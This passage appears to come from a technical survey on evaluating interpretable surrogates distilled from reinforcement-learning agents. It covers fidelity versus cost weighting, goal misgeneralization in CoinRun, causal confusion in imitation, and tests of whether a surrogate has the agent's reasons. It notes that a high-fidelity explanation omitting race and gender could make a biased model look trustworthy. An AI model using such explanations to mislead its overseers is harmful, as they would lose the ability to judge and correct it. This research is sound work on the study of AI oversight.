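Later methods adapt this idea. *MAVIPER* (Milani, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) extends it to teams by averaging the cost of one agent's worst action over what the other agents might do. *Critic-Driven Voronoi-Quantization for Distilling Deep RL Policies to Explainable Models* (Deproost, Steckelmacher and Nowé, 2026) divides the state space into regions with a simple controller in each. It uses the agent's critic, a network that estimates the value of the agent's actions, to find regions where the value is too low, and adds new controllers there.

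### Agents without Q-values

Many agents output a probability for each action but no Q-values. For these, Bastani and colleagues substitute $Q(s,a)=\log\pi(a\mid s)$. The weight is then $\log(0.98/0.01)\approx 4.6$ for a state where the agent gives its three actions probabilities of 98%, 1% and 1%, and $\log(0.40/0.30)\approx 0.29$ for a state where the probabilities are 40%, 30% and 30%.

The substitution of log-probabilities for Q-values comes from maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, which rewards an agent for keeping its choices varied. Such an agent strongly favors one action only where the choice matters, and its log-probabilities, suitably scaled, equal the Q-values up to a constant that cancels in the weight. This relationship may not hold for other agents. For example, an agent might assign 98% probability to one action even though the choice makes no difference to its return,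 and the weight would then mark a trivial state as critical.

If the agent returns only an action, the investigator can measure the loss directly, as long as her simulator can restore a saved state. She takes the surrogate's action from that state, lets the agent play on to the end, and averages the return over many runs. She then does the same starting with the agent's own action. The difference between the two averages estimates $\ell_t(s)$. She only needs to do this for states where the policies disagree, but it is still slow. If returns from the state have a standard deviation of 10 points, estimating the loss to within one point takes about 770 runs of each kind, or fewer if both kinds use the same random numbers.

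Grushin and colleagues use similar runs to measure what they call true criticality, the average drop in return when $n$ random actions replace the agent's. Taking $n$ greater than 1 reveals situations where the agent could recover from one wrong action but not from five in a row. To save time, they end each run once discounting has made later rewards negligible. With a discount factor of 0.99 and a tolerated error of 1%, this happens after 459 steps.

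### Ninety-nine per cent agreement and no reward

Bastani and colleagues constructed a task to show how poorly agreement with an agent can reflect the reward lost through disagreements. The task is a corridor with positions from $-k$ to $k$, where $k$ is 99 here. The agent starts at 0 and has up to 300 decisions. At position −98 it can go down to a prize of 300 points. Position 99 holds a prize of 299.5 points, and −99 is a dead end with no prize. Choosing an action that is unavailable at the current position ends the episode. The agent walks left to −98, goes down and collects 300 points.

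One surrogate always goes left and differs from the agent in only one of its 100 decisions, at position −98, where it walks past the prize. Its agreement is 99% and its return is 0. Another surrogate always goes right and has a return of 299.5, but its agreement is only 1%. It matches the agent only in the last of its 100 decisions, at position 99, where only one move is possible.

The losses explain both results. The surrogate that always goes left loses 300 points on its single disagreement. The one that always goes right loses nothing on its first 98 disagreements, because the agent could still turn round and reach the larger prize in time. The step from 98 to 99 removes that chance and loses half a point.

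VIPER's training weights do not reproduce this ranking because they use the loss from the worst action in each state. "Down" ends the episode everywhere except at −98, so the worst action loses 300 points in each of the 99 states where the rightward surrogate disagrees with the agent. The rightward surrogate's weighted disagreements add up to 29,700, compared with 300 for the surrogate that earns nothing. Weighting by the worst action is convenient for training, but an investigator who scores a finished surrogate knows which action it takes and should use the loss from that action.

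Someone who wants to explain the agent should be wary of the cost-based ranking too. The rightward surrogate is an excellent replacement for the agent, but its account of where the agent goes is completely wrong.

### The objection that cost rewards return

In *Fidelity-Induced Interpretable Policy Extraction for Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Chen and Tan (2023) make this objection to VIPER in general. They argue that its loss favours actions that lead to high returns and never explicitly measures likeness to the agent. If the tree is too small to copy the agent everywhere, training will put return ahead of likeness. Wherever the tree chooses a different action from the agent, its rules explain nothing about the agent's decision.

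The problem is clearest when the agent itself makes a mistake. Take the faulty cart-pole network described earlier, which pushes left when the pole leans 10° to the right, and suppose that a single push to the right would save the pole. At the first wrong push, the episode has three steps left, so $V = 3$. Pushing right would let it run for the remaining 320 steps. If the Q-values are accurate, the agent's action is the worst one, so VIPER's weight is $3-3=0$ and the state never enters the training set. A surrogate that pushes right has a loss of $3-320=-317$. This negative loss can cancel the losses from real errors elsewhere, so hiding the agent's fault improves the surrogate's score.

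Liu and colleagues' alternative, FIPE, subtracts from the return a penalty that grows with the squared difference between the agent's and the surrogate's action probabilities. After each round of training, it keeps the new tree only if the tree improves this score. It stores up to ten trees and drops the weakest after small test matches.

FIPE was tested on three battles in the strategy game *StarCraft II*, with each method trained ten times and results averaged over 20 test episodes per run. In the battle of two weak units against one strong one, VIPER's agreement with the agent fell to about 40%. Exact figures are reported for the other two battles, 3m (three marines) and 8m (eight marines). Besides decision trees, FIPE was tested with nearest neighbours, which copies the agent's action in the most similar recorded states, and with a support vector machine, which fits boundaries between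 the actions.

| Method | 3m: agreement | 3m: win rate | 8m: agreement | 8m: win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAgger, tree | 71.7% | 77.2% | 76.7% | 22.8% |
| VIPER, tree | 66.0% | 77.8% | 76.5% | 0.7% |
| FIPE, tree | 89.3% | 87.7% | 79.1% | 24.0% |
| FIPE, nearest neighbours | 92.3% | 94.4% | 77.4% | 64.3% |
| FIPE, support vector machine | 90.3% | 86.2% | 76.9% | 78.8% |

The 3m results fit the objection. VIPER won as often as DAgger but matched the agent in fewer states, and FIPE's tree matched the agent far more often than either. The comparison does not show how much of FIPE's higher match rate comes from the penalty, because FIPE also selects its trees differently.

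The 8m results are harder to reconcile with the objection. If VIPER traded likeness for return, it should have won more often than DAgger, but it matched the agent equally well and hardly won at all. Its weights therefore seem to have improved neither return nor likeness in this battle. Liu and colleagues suggest that its resampling discards too many useful states.

The same column contains the best argument *for* weighting disagreements. VIPER's tree and the support vector machine agree with the agent in 76.5% and 76.9% of decisions, but one wins 0.7% of its battles and the other 78.8%. Since their agreement rates are nearly equal, the gap in wins must come from which decisions they get wrong and what those errors lead to. That difference matters to someone choosing between the two as a guide to a winning agent.

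Vos and Verwer (2023), in *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes*, make the opposite criticism of VIPER, that it puts too much weight on imitation. They computed trees of depth three that directly maximise return, and compared them with VIPER's on 13 small tasks. With two hours of computation, their trees did better on eight and equally well on three. The largest *Frozen Lake* task, in which an agent crosses slippery ice without falling into holes, shows why. On a scale where random play scores 0 and the best possible policy scores 1, VIPER scored 0.19 and the directly optimised tree 0.68. The agent that VIPER copied often crosses the right-hand side of the lake, so VIPER used some of its tree's eight leaves to describe what the agent does there, even though the tree is too simple to follow the agent's route and never reaches that side.

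Those leaves are wasted in a tree meant to replace the agent, but they may be the most useful ones in a tree meant to explain it, since they describe states the agent actually visits. VIPER is a compromise between the two purposes. It was designed to produce trees that can be verified and run, and Milani and colleagues likewise judge their trees by performance because they intend to deploy them instead of the original agents.

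### Why a user still needs the costs

A defender of cost-weighting can reply that users most need to know about the disagreements with the worst consequences. An operator who relies on surrogate C will misjudge how the agent acts at the cliff, and may trust it there or take over at the wrong moment. *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States* (2018) supports this reply. In its user studies, showing people how a policy acts in its critical states was a promising way to help them judge whether to trust it.

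The reply justifies looking at costly disagreements first, but it doesn't justify using return as the measure of an explanation. Return allows gains and losses to cancel, as the cart-pole fault shows. Taking the absolute value of each difference prevents this. Over $n$ states from the agent's own episodes, the average cost of disagreement is

$$C = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|Q(s_i,\pi(s_i))-Q(s_i,\hat\pi(s_i))\right|.$$

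$C$ now penalizes the surrogate that hides the cart-pole fault by 317 points for that state. It no longer adds up to the return gap, but that isn't necessary for an explanation. $C$ still ignores disagreements between equally good actions, so the rightward surrogate in the corridor would score almost perfectly in the 98 states before the agent reaches the prize, and only the unweighted agreement would show that it walks the wrong way.

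### What the costs take for granted

The Q-values have to be accurate, even for actions the agent rarely tries and so has learnt least about. Worst-action weights are particularly sensitive to errors because they depend on the highest and lowest estimates. Suppose all 18 Atari actions are equally good in some state, but each estimate has an independent error with a standard deviation of one point. The highest estimate will then exceed the lowest by about 3.6 points on average, so the state will look moderately critical even though the choice of action doesn't matter.

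Using the agent's own Q-values also assumes that they reflect the real stakes. If they miss a danger, they will be about equal for the safe and the dangerous action, and a disagreement there will get almost no weight. *Safety Margins for Reinforcement Learning* (2023) warns that a policy may not account for its own failings, and found a noisy relationship between quick estimates of criticality and the true values from simulation.

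Grushin and colleagues measured how useful such noisy estimates are. They calibrated a quick estimate against simulated runs and converted it into a safety margin, the number of random actions an agent can probably take before its expected loss exceeds a chosen limit. For an agent playing the Atari game *Beamrider*, the 5% of decisions with the smallest margins contained 47% of the moments when it lost. That is more than nine times what a random 5% would contain, but over half of the losses still occurred in states with larger margins.

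A mismatch between the agent's estimate of the stakes and the simulated stakes is also a finding about the agent. *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States* leaves open how to judge a policy that performs well but treats the wrong states as critical, though it suggests that such a policy will fail in situations outside its training. An investigator who weights disagreements only by the agent's estimates could miss such a policy, so she should also use simulation to check some of the disagreements that those estimates rate as harmless.

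Even perfect Q-values measure only what the reward measures. Suppose a driving agent earns points for progress and loses them for collisions, and it regularly passes within 20 centimetres of cyclists without touching them. A surrogate that leaves them a metre of room loses no reward by disagreeing with the agent, but a road-safety auditor would consider this the most important difference in the comparison. The auditor can replace the reward with another quantity, such as the number of steps spent within a metre of a cyclist, and estimate its Q-values by simulation. The return identity holds for any quantity that adds up over the steps of an episode, because its proof doesn't assume that the agent was trained on that quantity.

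### Reporting both scores

Agreement and cost each miss something, and a report should give both, with a breakdown by type of state. Here are the two surrogates from the cliff road beside a third, which is wrong everywhere on the plain and right everywhere on the track:

| | Surrogate P | Surrogate C | Wrong on the whole plain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement, all states | 98.0% | 98.0% | 4.0% |
| Agreement, plain | 97.9% | 100% | 0% |
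| Agreement, cliff track | 100% | 50% | 100% |
| Average cost per decision, in points | 0.01 | 2.00 | 0.48 |

Agreement alone does not distinguish P from C. Cost alone ranks the third surrogate above C, although the third surrogate predicts the agent's action in only one state in 25. The breakdown shows where each surrogate is reliable, and it does not depend on Q-values.

The investigator should describe the types in terms the agent's users would recognise, such as "on the cliff track" or "within two metres of a cyclist". Types based only on estimated cost would inherit all the errors in the Q-values. She should also state how many episodes each type draws on, since surrogate C's cost comes entirely from 40 track states, which may belong to only two drives along the cliff.

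The evaluator should list separately the disagreements in which the surrogate's action is better than the agent's. A high average cost might mean that the surrogate's actions are much worse than the agent's, or that they are much better. Someone who studies the surrogate to understand the agent would underrate the agent in the first case and miss its mistakes in the second.

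## How a surrogate can match the actions and get the reasons wrong

Every score so far, weighted or not, compares only actions. Many rules can produce the same actions in the states an agent visits, so a surrogate can reproduce nearly all of the agent's behaviour with a rule the agent does not follow.

### The coin and the wall

In a hypothetical platform game, a player runs and jumps from left to right through levels 100 steps long. Touching a coin earns the reward and ends the level. In 49 levels out of 50, the coin is against the right-hand wall. In the other level, it hangs at a random point along the way, high enough for the player to run underneath. An agent trained only on levels with the coin at the wall learnt to head for the wall. An investigator distils a surrogate from the agent's play, and the surrogate's rule is to head for the coin.

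Both rules prescribe the same actions, including jumps over obstacles, until the player has run under the coin. After that, the agent keeps going right, whereas the surrogate would turn back. In the one level in 50 where the coin is placed randomly, it is halfway along on average, so the rules differ in about half of that level's states, or 1% of all states. Fidelity is 99% overall but 0% in the states where the coin is behind the player.

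Any two rules have 0% agreement on the states where they differ, so the zero by itself is not a finding. These states matter because they are the only ones in which an observer could tell a player who wants the coin from a player who wants the wall.

The refinements described earlier do not help much. If the agent jumps in a fifth of the states, Cohen's kappa is still 0.97, and more recordings only narrow the interval around 99%. Letting the surrogate play makes matters worse. The surrogate jumps for a hanging coin as soon as it is underneath the coin, which ends the level before the coin can be behind it, so agreement on the surrogate's own states is 99.98%. If the coin were hung at a random point in every level, agreement on the agent's states would fall to about 50%, even though neither policy had changed.

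In general, let $D$ be the set of states in which two rules prescribe different actions, and $d(D)$ the share of test states that fall in it. Then

$$F_d = 1-d(D).$$

A high fidelity score means that the test rarely reaches $D$, the set of states where the surrogate and the agent choose different actions. Even at 100% fidelity, $D$ may contain states that the test missed. If $m$ states never occur in the recordings and each allows $K$ actions, $K^m$ deterministic policies match the recordings perfectly. With ten such states and four actions, that is more than a million policies. A tree-fitting algorithm selects one of them by criteria such as how cleanly a feature separates the actions, while the agent's training selected one by different criteria.

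### Agents that learnt the wrong goal

The coin example simplifies an experiment by Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They trained agents on CoinRun, a platform game with automatically generated levels, and always placed the coin at the right-hand end, next to a wall. They then moved the coin to random reachable places. The agents still dodged enemies and obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. This is an example of goal misgeneralization, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new environment but pursues a goal other than the one its designers rewarded.

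Distillation has the same weakness as the agent's training. The reward did not distinguish "reach the coin" from "go right", and the agent learnt to go right. The agent's actions on ordinary levels do not distinguish the two either, so a tree trained to copy them may learn to reach the coin. Langosco and colleagues compare their result to experimental unidentifiability, a known difficulty in inferring a reward function from behaviour. The observed behaviour is optimal under two reward functions, but the optimal behaviour under each would differ in situations that nobody observed.

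Even "heads for the wall" was the wrong account of the real agent, which moves right and had stopped only because the wall blocked it. When the researchers made the end wall permeable, the agent ran through it all 114 times it got there. With 95% confidence, exceptions make up less than 2.6% of such cases.

The agent's critic had instead learnt to estimate the highest future return just before the wall, and a visible coin made no discernible difference to these estimates. An investigator who used them to weight disagreements would not discover that turning back for the coin earns the reward.

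Checking outcomes can miss the error too. *CoinRun* (2023), a paper named after the game, repeated the experiment, and its agent collected the coin in 59.13% of levels where the coin had moved. A scripted player that only ran or jumped to the right collected it in 55.50%. The paper suggests that the agent may have done slightly better because it was skilled at avoiding monsters and lava. If someone tested the coin-seeking surrogate on whether the agent ends up with the coin, the surrogate's prediction would be right in most levels.

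The 59% also shows that the definition is incomplete. Langosco and colleagues require that the agent act in a goal-directed way and still earn low reward, but *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that they do not formally define "low". A surrogate's account of the goal can be wrong at any level of reward.

Researchers have since mostly studied how much variety in training prevents the problem. In Langosco and colleagues' own tests, placing the coin at random in 2% of training levels helped greatly. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicated the original failure and found that spreading the coins over the rightmost fifth of the level was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues used three grid worlds and varied the share of levels that distinguish the intended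 goal from a substitute. Standard training produced the wrong goal until that share reached about 10% in two of the worlds, while 1% was enough in the third.

No fixed fidelity threshold can therefore rule out a surrogate that gets the reasons wrong. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also prove that if distinguishing levels make up at most a share $\varepsilon$ of training, and training accepts any policy whose return, scaled from 0 to 1, is within $\varepsilon$ of the best, it may accept one that pursues the wrong goal everywhere. The formula for $F_d$ implies the same for surrogates, so an investigator who accepts any tree with 99% fidelity may accept the coin-seeking one.

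### Imitators that brake because the brake light is on

In goal misgeneralization the agent makes the mistake, but research on imitation has found cases where the imitator makes it, which is closer to what happens in distillation. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes a network that learns to drive from recordings of an expert. Its input includes the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. Drivers brake for several steps at a time, so the light at one step predicts braking at the next. The network learns to brake when the light is on, which fits the recordings well but makes it drive badly.

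The network treats the light as a cause of braking, when it is an effect. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) traces the correlation between the light and braking to a hidden common cause, the hazard on the road. In effect, the network repeats the driver's last action, as the baseline in the earlier driving example did, although its rule appears to be about the light.

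de Haan and colleagues tested the effect on five tasks: a car that has to climb a hill, a hopping robot and three Atari games. They trained two sets of imitators with the same network design on the same recordings. One set could see the expert's previous action, for instance as a small number in the corner of the screen, and the other could not. All the imitators had almost no error on held-out recordings. Those that saw the previous action nevertheless needed many more recordings to perform as well as the others, or never did. In *Pong*, they had the lower error on the recordings and still earned less reward.

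A simulated driving study that de Haan and colleagues reproduce shows the same reversal. A network that received the car's past positions predicted the recorded actions better than one that did not, but it covered only 54% of the distance and had nearly twice as many collisions, though the collision counts varied widely between runs. Poor driving could have other causes, such as compounding error. The five-task experiment is stronger evidence because its two sets of imitators differed only in whether they received the previous action.

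More data may not solve the problem. *Causal Machine Learning* (2022), a survey, describes a study in which a system learnt a reward function from people's choices between pairs of trajectories. The system relied on the wrong features in three robot tasks, even with many comparisons.

De Haan and colleagues are concerned with bad driving, which at least reveals the fault. A surrogate built for explanation may never drive, so the fault could go unnoticed. People using it would wrongly conclude that the agent brakes because of a dashboard light, and a fidelity score close to 100% would seem to confirm this.

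### Where the wrong rule comes from

Correlated features are the most common reason a surrogate matches an agent's actions but gets its reasons wrong. *How do I fool you?* (Lakkaraju and Bastani, 2020) proves with a small example that this can happen even when fidelity is perfect. In the example, two features, $x_1$ and $x_2$, are equal in every case that occurs. The black box outputs 1 when $x_2\ge 0$ and the explanation outputs 1 when $x_1\ge 0$, so they always agree even though they use different features. *CIVIL* (2025) gives a physical example, in which a robot learns to pick up a cup that always stands next to a bowl. The robot may be locating the cup by looking at the bowl, which works as long as the bowl stays next to the cup.

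The way people collect recordings can create such correlations. Suppose half of an investigator's recordings come from a motorway by day and half from a city by night. Within each half, brightness carries no information about the type of road, but in the pooled data it predicts the road perfectly. Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, derive how strong the link is when two equally large collections have no values in common:

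$$\bar I = \frac{4}{C+4}.$$

$\bar I$ runs from 0 for unrelated factors to 1 for factors that determine each other. $C$ is the total variety, in bits, of both factors within the two collections. If neither factor varies within either collection, $\bar I = 1$. If each factor takes eight equally likely values in each collection, $C = 12$ and $\bar I = 0.25$.

Robots trained on pooled collections do learn these links. When Xing and colleagues asked three robot policies to put a spoon on a towel, all three went for a Coke can, which belonged to a task from a different collection. A surrogate may therefore split on the sensible feature of a correlated pair while the agent relies on the background.

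A surrogate that gets the reasons wrong can mislead people who are trying to explain failures. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) describes a robot that had to pull a book off a shelf, using one motion if another book lay on top of it and a different motion if not. In the training demonstrations, each motion mostly occurred in front of one background colour. When the robot failed in front of a white background, a method that trained classifiers to separate failures from successes apparently attributed the failure to the stacked book, although the white background was the cause.

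A surrogate can also go wrong when its inputs differ from the agent's, since it may split on a feature that the agent never had. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, finds this error in an analysis of COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to predict reoffending. ProPublica reporters fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, found that race mattered in their model, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin argues that COMPAS may depend on race only through race's correlation with age and criminal history.

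The opposite mismatch occurs when the surrogate lacks an input that the agent uses. Langosco and colleagues trained another agent to collect keys and open chests in a maze. The keys it had already collected appeared in the top right corner of the screen, and the agent occasionally spent the rest of the episode trying to reach them. A tree that received only the positions of objects in the maze would have no feature for these displayed keys. It might instead represent the behaviour as a preference for the top right corner, which would match the actions until someone moved the display.

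Agents with memory can cause a similar error. Suppose an agent driving a car passes a sign for a 30 mph zone and remembers it until the zone ends. The surrogate receives only the current state, which includes the car's speed but no longer shows the sign. It learns to hold the speed at 30 whenever the speed is about 30. If it is wrong only during the ten steps in which the car slows down or speeds up, it matches 95% of 200 decisions. But when the car is doing 30 behind a tractor on an open road, the surrogate predicts that the agent will hold that speed, while the agent actually accelerates as soon as it can overtake.

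Finally, if an agent has two strategies, a small tree may merge them. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) found that a network trained to reach cheese in mazes pursues several goals depending on the context. "It goes to the corner" and "it goes to the cheese" would both be wrong accounts of such an agent. Suppose it goes left for the cheese in 60% of the states in one leaf and right for the corner in 40%. The tree hides the second strategy if it outputs only the most frequent action, and wrongly describes the agent as choosing at random if it outputs the frequencies.

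### Trust in a model that used race and gender

Lakkaraju and Bastani measured how such errors can affect people who rely on an explanation. They recruited 47 law students, all at least somewhat familiar with how judges decide on bail. The students reviewed 37 facts about defendants and most wanted a model to ignore race and gender. The researchers then built a model that used both to predict whether a defendant would flee or reoffend, and prepared three explanations that matched its predictions in 97.3% to 98.9% of held-out cases.

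In the main study, each of 41 students saw either the model's actual rules or one of the explanations and said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

| What the students saw | Fidelity | Would trust the model |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own rules | 100% | 9.1% |
| Explanation with race and gender | 98.9% | 10% |
| Explanation without race and gender | 97.3% | 70% |
| Explanation without them, but with past jail terms and missed court dates | 98.2% | 88% |

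The last row lists facts that the students considered relevant but the model did not use. Leaving out race and gender raised trust at least sevenfold, while fidelity differed by less than two percentage points. The students' written reasons also mostly concerned race and gender. All the students had read a warning that the explanations showed correlations, not causes.

Each group had only about ten members, so the percentages are rough. But if 9.1% stands for one student in 11 and 70% for seven in ten, a difference that large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. How far the finding extends to agents is less certain, because these students judged a classifier on a subject where they already knew which features were unacceptable. Someone watching a game-playing agent may have no such expectations, and would then be even less likely to suspect that the explanation had omitted a feature.

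Someone who wanted people to accept a biased model could present a surrogate that matches the model's predictions but leaves out the objectionable features.

### Must an explanation be wrong somewhere?

Rudin objects to explaining one model with another. She writes that "explanations must be wrong" because a surrogate that matched the original completely would make the original unnecessary. Any other surrogate is wrong for some inputs, and its reader usually cannot tell which. If a surrogate agrees with the original 90% of the time, Rudin counts one explanation in ten as incorrect and concludes that people can trust neither model. She would call surrogates "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations.

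Her figure of one in ten assumes that an explanation is correct whenever the predicted action is correct. In the coin example, the surrogate predicts 99% of the agent's actions, but its explanation, "it goes this way because the coin is there", is false every time. A reader may still be able to handle errors in the predicted actions if the investigator breaks agreement down by type of state.

The usual reply is that a surrogate only needs to predict behaviour, not copy the mechanism. A harbour master can predict high water from a tide table compiled from past records, without any account of gravity. Bewley calls a surrogate of this kind a "scientific instrument" for examining the agent, and asks researchers to display its uncertainties openly. But he also wants it to explain the agent's actions and reveal its biases. Both take more than prediction, and a high fidelity score does not show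 that a surrogate can do either.

Radulovic, Bifet and Suchanek (2023) make a more modest claim about reasons in *BELLA*. They accept that nobody can be sure afterwards which features contributed to an output, since the model may have chosen it at random. But if many inputs with similar values for certain features receive similar outputs, they think it fair to infer that those features *may* have contributed. In the coin game, thousands of states support that inference for the coin, and just as many for the wall. The investigator still has to test this hypothesis by changing inputs and querying the agent.

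A surrogate that is right for the wrong reasons can still predict what the agent will do next in conditions like those of the recordings. An operator can use it to anticipate braking on a familiar route, for example, but its predictions may fail if conditions on that route change.

Rudin's objection holds when the question is about the agent's reasons or how it would act if conditions changed. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026) uses the term "interpretability gap" for the distance between what a model does and what people understand about how it does it. A score based on actions alone does not measure that gap. A court that asks whether a decision depended on race needs the actual reasons. So does an operator who moves an agent to a new city, because features that were correlated in the old city may not be correlated in the new one.

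For high-stakes decisions, Rudin recommends using a readable model from the start. Her evidence comes mainly from tabular data with meaningful features, where simple models often predict as well as complex ones. For example, a rule list that uses only age and the number of past crimes is as accurate as COMPAS. Her case is weaker for agents that act on images, since even VIPER's best tree for *Pong* had hundreds of nodes, too many for a person to follow.

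Engineers also need the right reasons to fix the agent. If they believed the coin-seeking surrogate, they would think the agent was aiming for the coin and sometimes running underneath it, and they might train it to jump better. The agent would jump better but still head for the wall. To make it collect the coin, they would have to train it on levels where the coin is away from the wall.

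## Testing whether the surrogate has the right reasons

An investigator can test a surrogate's reasons even if the agent is a black box, though some tests need more access than others. If she has only recordings of the agent, she can check whether they fit only one rule. If she can also query the agent, she can compare how it and the surrogate respond to new and edited states. If she can access the agent's network, she can change values inside it.

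### Refitting the surrogate

Suppose a tree matches a driving agent in 97% of states, and its first split is on the dashboard light that comes on when the car brakes. The investigator draws a new set of episodes at random from her recordings, with replacement, and fits a new tree. She does this 20 times and scores every tree on the same held-out episodes. If $A$ and $B$ are the sets of features that two trees use, their overlap is

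$$J = \frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}.$$

If one tree uses distance, speed and the light, and another uses distance, speed and lane position, they share two of the four features used across both trees, so $J = 0.5$. A feature near the bottom of a tree may affect very few decisions, so it is better to compute $J$ for each test state, using only the features on the path the state follows in each tree, and average the results.

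If all 20 trees score between 96.5% and 97.2%, but 11 split first on the light and nine on the distance to the obstacle ahead, the recordings do not show which feature the agent uses. The investigator can also delete the light from the data and refit. If fidelity stays at 97%, she has no evidence from the recordings that the agent uses the light. If it drops to 85%, the light carries information that the other features lack, but it may only be a proxy for something that the agent receives and the surrogate does not.

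*Surrogate Modeling and Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Complex Systems* (2025) similarly compares several surrogates of one computer simulation, correlating their predictions and, separately, their SHAP values. SHAP values divide a prediction among the features according to how much it changes, on average, when each feature's value becomes known. Pairs of surrogates that made similar predictions also tended to have similar SHAP values, with a correlation of about 0.85. The paper takes consistent explanations as a sign that a surrogate's "internal causal mapping" is robust.

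Surrogates that use the same feature can all be wrong in the same way. If the light separates braking from driving slightly more cleanly than distance does, the fitting algorithm will choose the light in all 20 refits, even if the agent never responds to it. Refits that choose different features are clearer evidence that the reasons are uncertain, unless those features describe the same thing, such as the distance to an obstacle in metres and the time to reach it at a fixed speed.

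### Shifting the states

The refitted trees also suggest which states to try next. Where a tree that uses the light and a tree that uses distance prescribe different actions, the agent's own action counts against at least one of them. Such states may be rare in the recordings, so the investigator looks for a shifted environment in which they are common, for instance one with a faulty brake light, and runs the agent there. If $d$ is the original distribution of states and $d'$ the shifted one, she reports both scores and the drop,

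$$\Delta F = F_d - F_{d'}.$$

Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, measured such drops for small language models. They trained two-layer networks to complete strings of nested brackets such as ([]){}, using 20 types of bracket nested up to ten deep. Each network compares vectors to set the weight it gives each earlier symbol. They simplified these vectors in the second layer, either by keeping only their few main directions or by replacing each vector with the nearest of a small set of typical ones. Researchers commonly simplify vectors in these ways to make a network's workings readable.

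The simplified network, with only four directions left, matched nearly 100% of the original's predictions on strings whose pattern of opening and closing brackets had occurred in training. On new patterns, the original was still almost perfect, but the simplified network's predictions often differed. The simplified network also failed at depths of 11 and 12, where the original often succeeded. Friedman and colleagues suggest that the simplified vectors keep coarse information, such as whether the depth is odd or even, which is enough only for strings with familiar patterns.

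A different simplification, which made the network give all its weight to the single highest-scoring symbol, erred in the opposite direction. It matched the original on new patterns of any length, but on deeper nesting it did slightly better than the original, which was right about 75% of the time. Someone who studied the simplified version would therefore have overestimated the original. Because this surrogate passed one test of generalisation and failed another, a pass supports a surrogate only under the shift tested.

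In a second experiment, Friedman and colleagues trained larger networks to predict the next character in Java programs. The simplified versions matched the originals less often on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java, but more deeply nested Java programs did not lower the match rate. The gap was largest where the network had to copy a name from earlier in the program. Simplifying one component involved in copying reduced the match rate to 75% on Java and to as little as 61% on the other languages.

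These networks were small, and the researchers simplified only one component at a time. But the simplified versions kept almost all of the original network, so there is no more reason to expect a tree that shares no parts with its agent to stay faithful when the inputs shift. In 2026, Barez and colleagues still listed as an open problem how to establish that a readable surrogate has the same mechanism as the model it imitates. They also reported that tools for monitoring and steering a network's internals often work on familiar inputs but degrade on others.

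A large drop does not prove that the surrogate uses the wrong features. It may use distance and speed, as the agent does, but with thresholds that it learnt only at town speeds and that are wrong on a motorway. The agent may also switch to some other behaviour in unfamiliar surroundings, and its actions there would then be poor evidence of its reasons in familiar ones.

### Editing one feature at a time

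To find out which features matter, the investigator changes one feature and leaves the rest alone. She picks a state $s$ in which the two policies agree, changes a single feature to get an edited state $s'$, and queries both policies again. For each edit $i$, let $c_i$ be 1 if the agent's action changes and 0 if it does not, and let $\hat c_i$ be the same for the surrogate. Two ratios summarise the results:

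$$R_{\text{edit}} = \frac{\sum_i c_i\hat c_i}{\sum_i c_i}, \qquad P_{\text{edit}} = \frac{\sum_i c_i\hat c_i}{\sum_i \hat c_i}.$$

$R_{\text{edit}}$ is the share of the agent's changes that the surrogate also makes, and $P_{\text{edit}}$ is the share of the surrogate's changes that the agent also makes. With more than two actions, a shared change should count only if both policies switch to the same new action.

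Suppose the investigator makes 1,000 edits, 200 to each of five features. The driving agent's action changes in 200 cases, the surrogate's in 180, and both change in 60. The surrogate therefore responds to $60/200 = 30\%$ of the edits that change the agent's action, and a third of the edits it responds to also change the agent's action, although the two policies agree on 97% of unedited states. If the two sets of changes were unrelated, she would still expect $200\times180/1{,}000 = 36$ joint changes, so the surrogate is better than chance, but not by much.

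She should not score this test by simple agreement. Both actions change in 60 cases and both stay the same in 680, so the two policies respond alike to $60+680 = 740$ edits, or 74%. A surrogate that ignored every edit would score higher, matching the agent on 80%.

The breakdown by feature is usually more informative than the totals:

| Edited feature | Agent changes | Surrogate changes | Both change |
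|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to obstacle | 130 | 40 | 35 |
| Own speed | 60 | 30 | 22 |
| Dashboard brake light | 4 | 105 | 2 |
| Lane position | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| Brightness | 0 | 0 | 0 |

More than half of the surrogate's changes come from the light, which hardly affects the agent. The surrogate also misses most of the agent's responses to distance. Sieusahai and Guzdial ran half of this test when they altered the sprites that mattered most to their surrogate of an Atari agent. Their result resembles $P_{\text{edit}}$ and cannot reveal a feature that the agent uses but the surrogate does not.

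For a numerical feature, the investigator can also locate the agent's threshold. If the agent brakes for an obstacle at 5 metres but not at 50, and switches only once in between, repeatedly halving the interval locates the switch to within 10 centimetres in nine queries. She can then compare it with the threshold in the tree.

Single edits can miss features that back each other up. Suppose the agent brakes if either its camera or its radar detects an obstacle. When both do, removing the obstacle from only one of them doesn't stop the agent from braking, so neither appears to matter. Editing features in pairs solves this, but 20 features form 190 pairs, and larger groups quickly become too numerous to test. The 95% interval around 30% would be about ±6 points if the agent's 200 changes were independent. Because the changes are not independent, the uncertainty is larger, and the investigator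 should resample whole episodes as before.

### Edited states that cannot occur

Many edits produce impossible states, as many generated neighbours do. If the brake light is wired to turn on exactly when the driver presses the pedal, no real car has the light on and the pedal up, so the agent's action in that state may be little evidence of how it drives.

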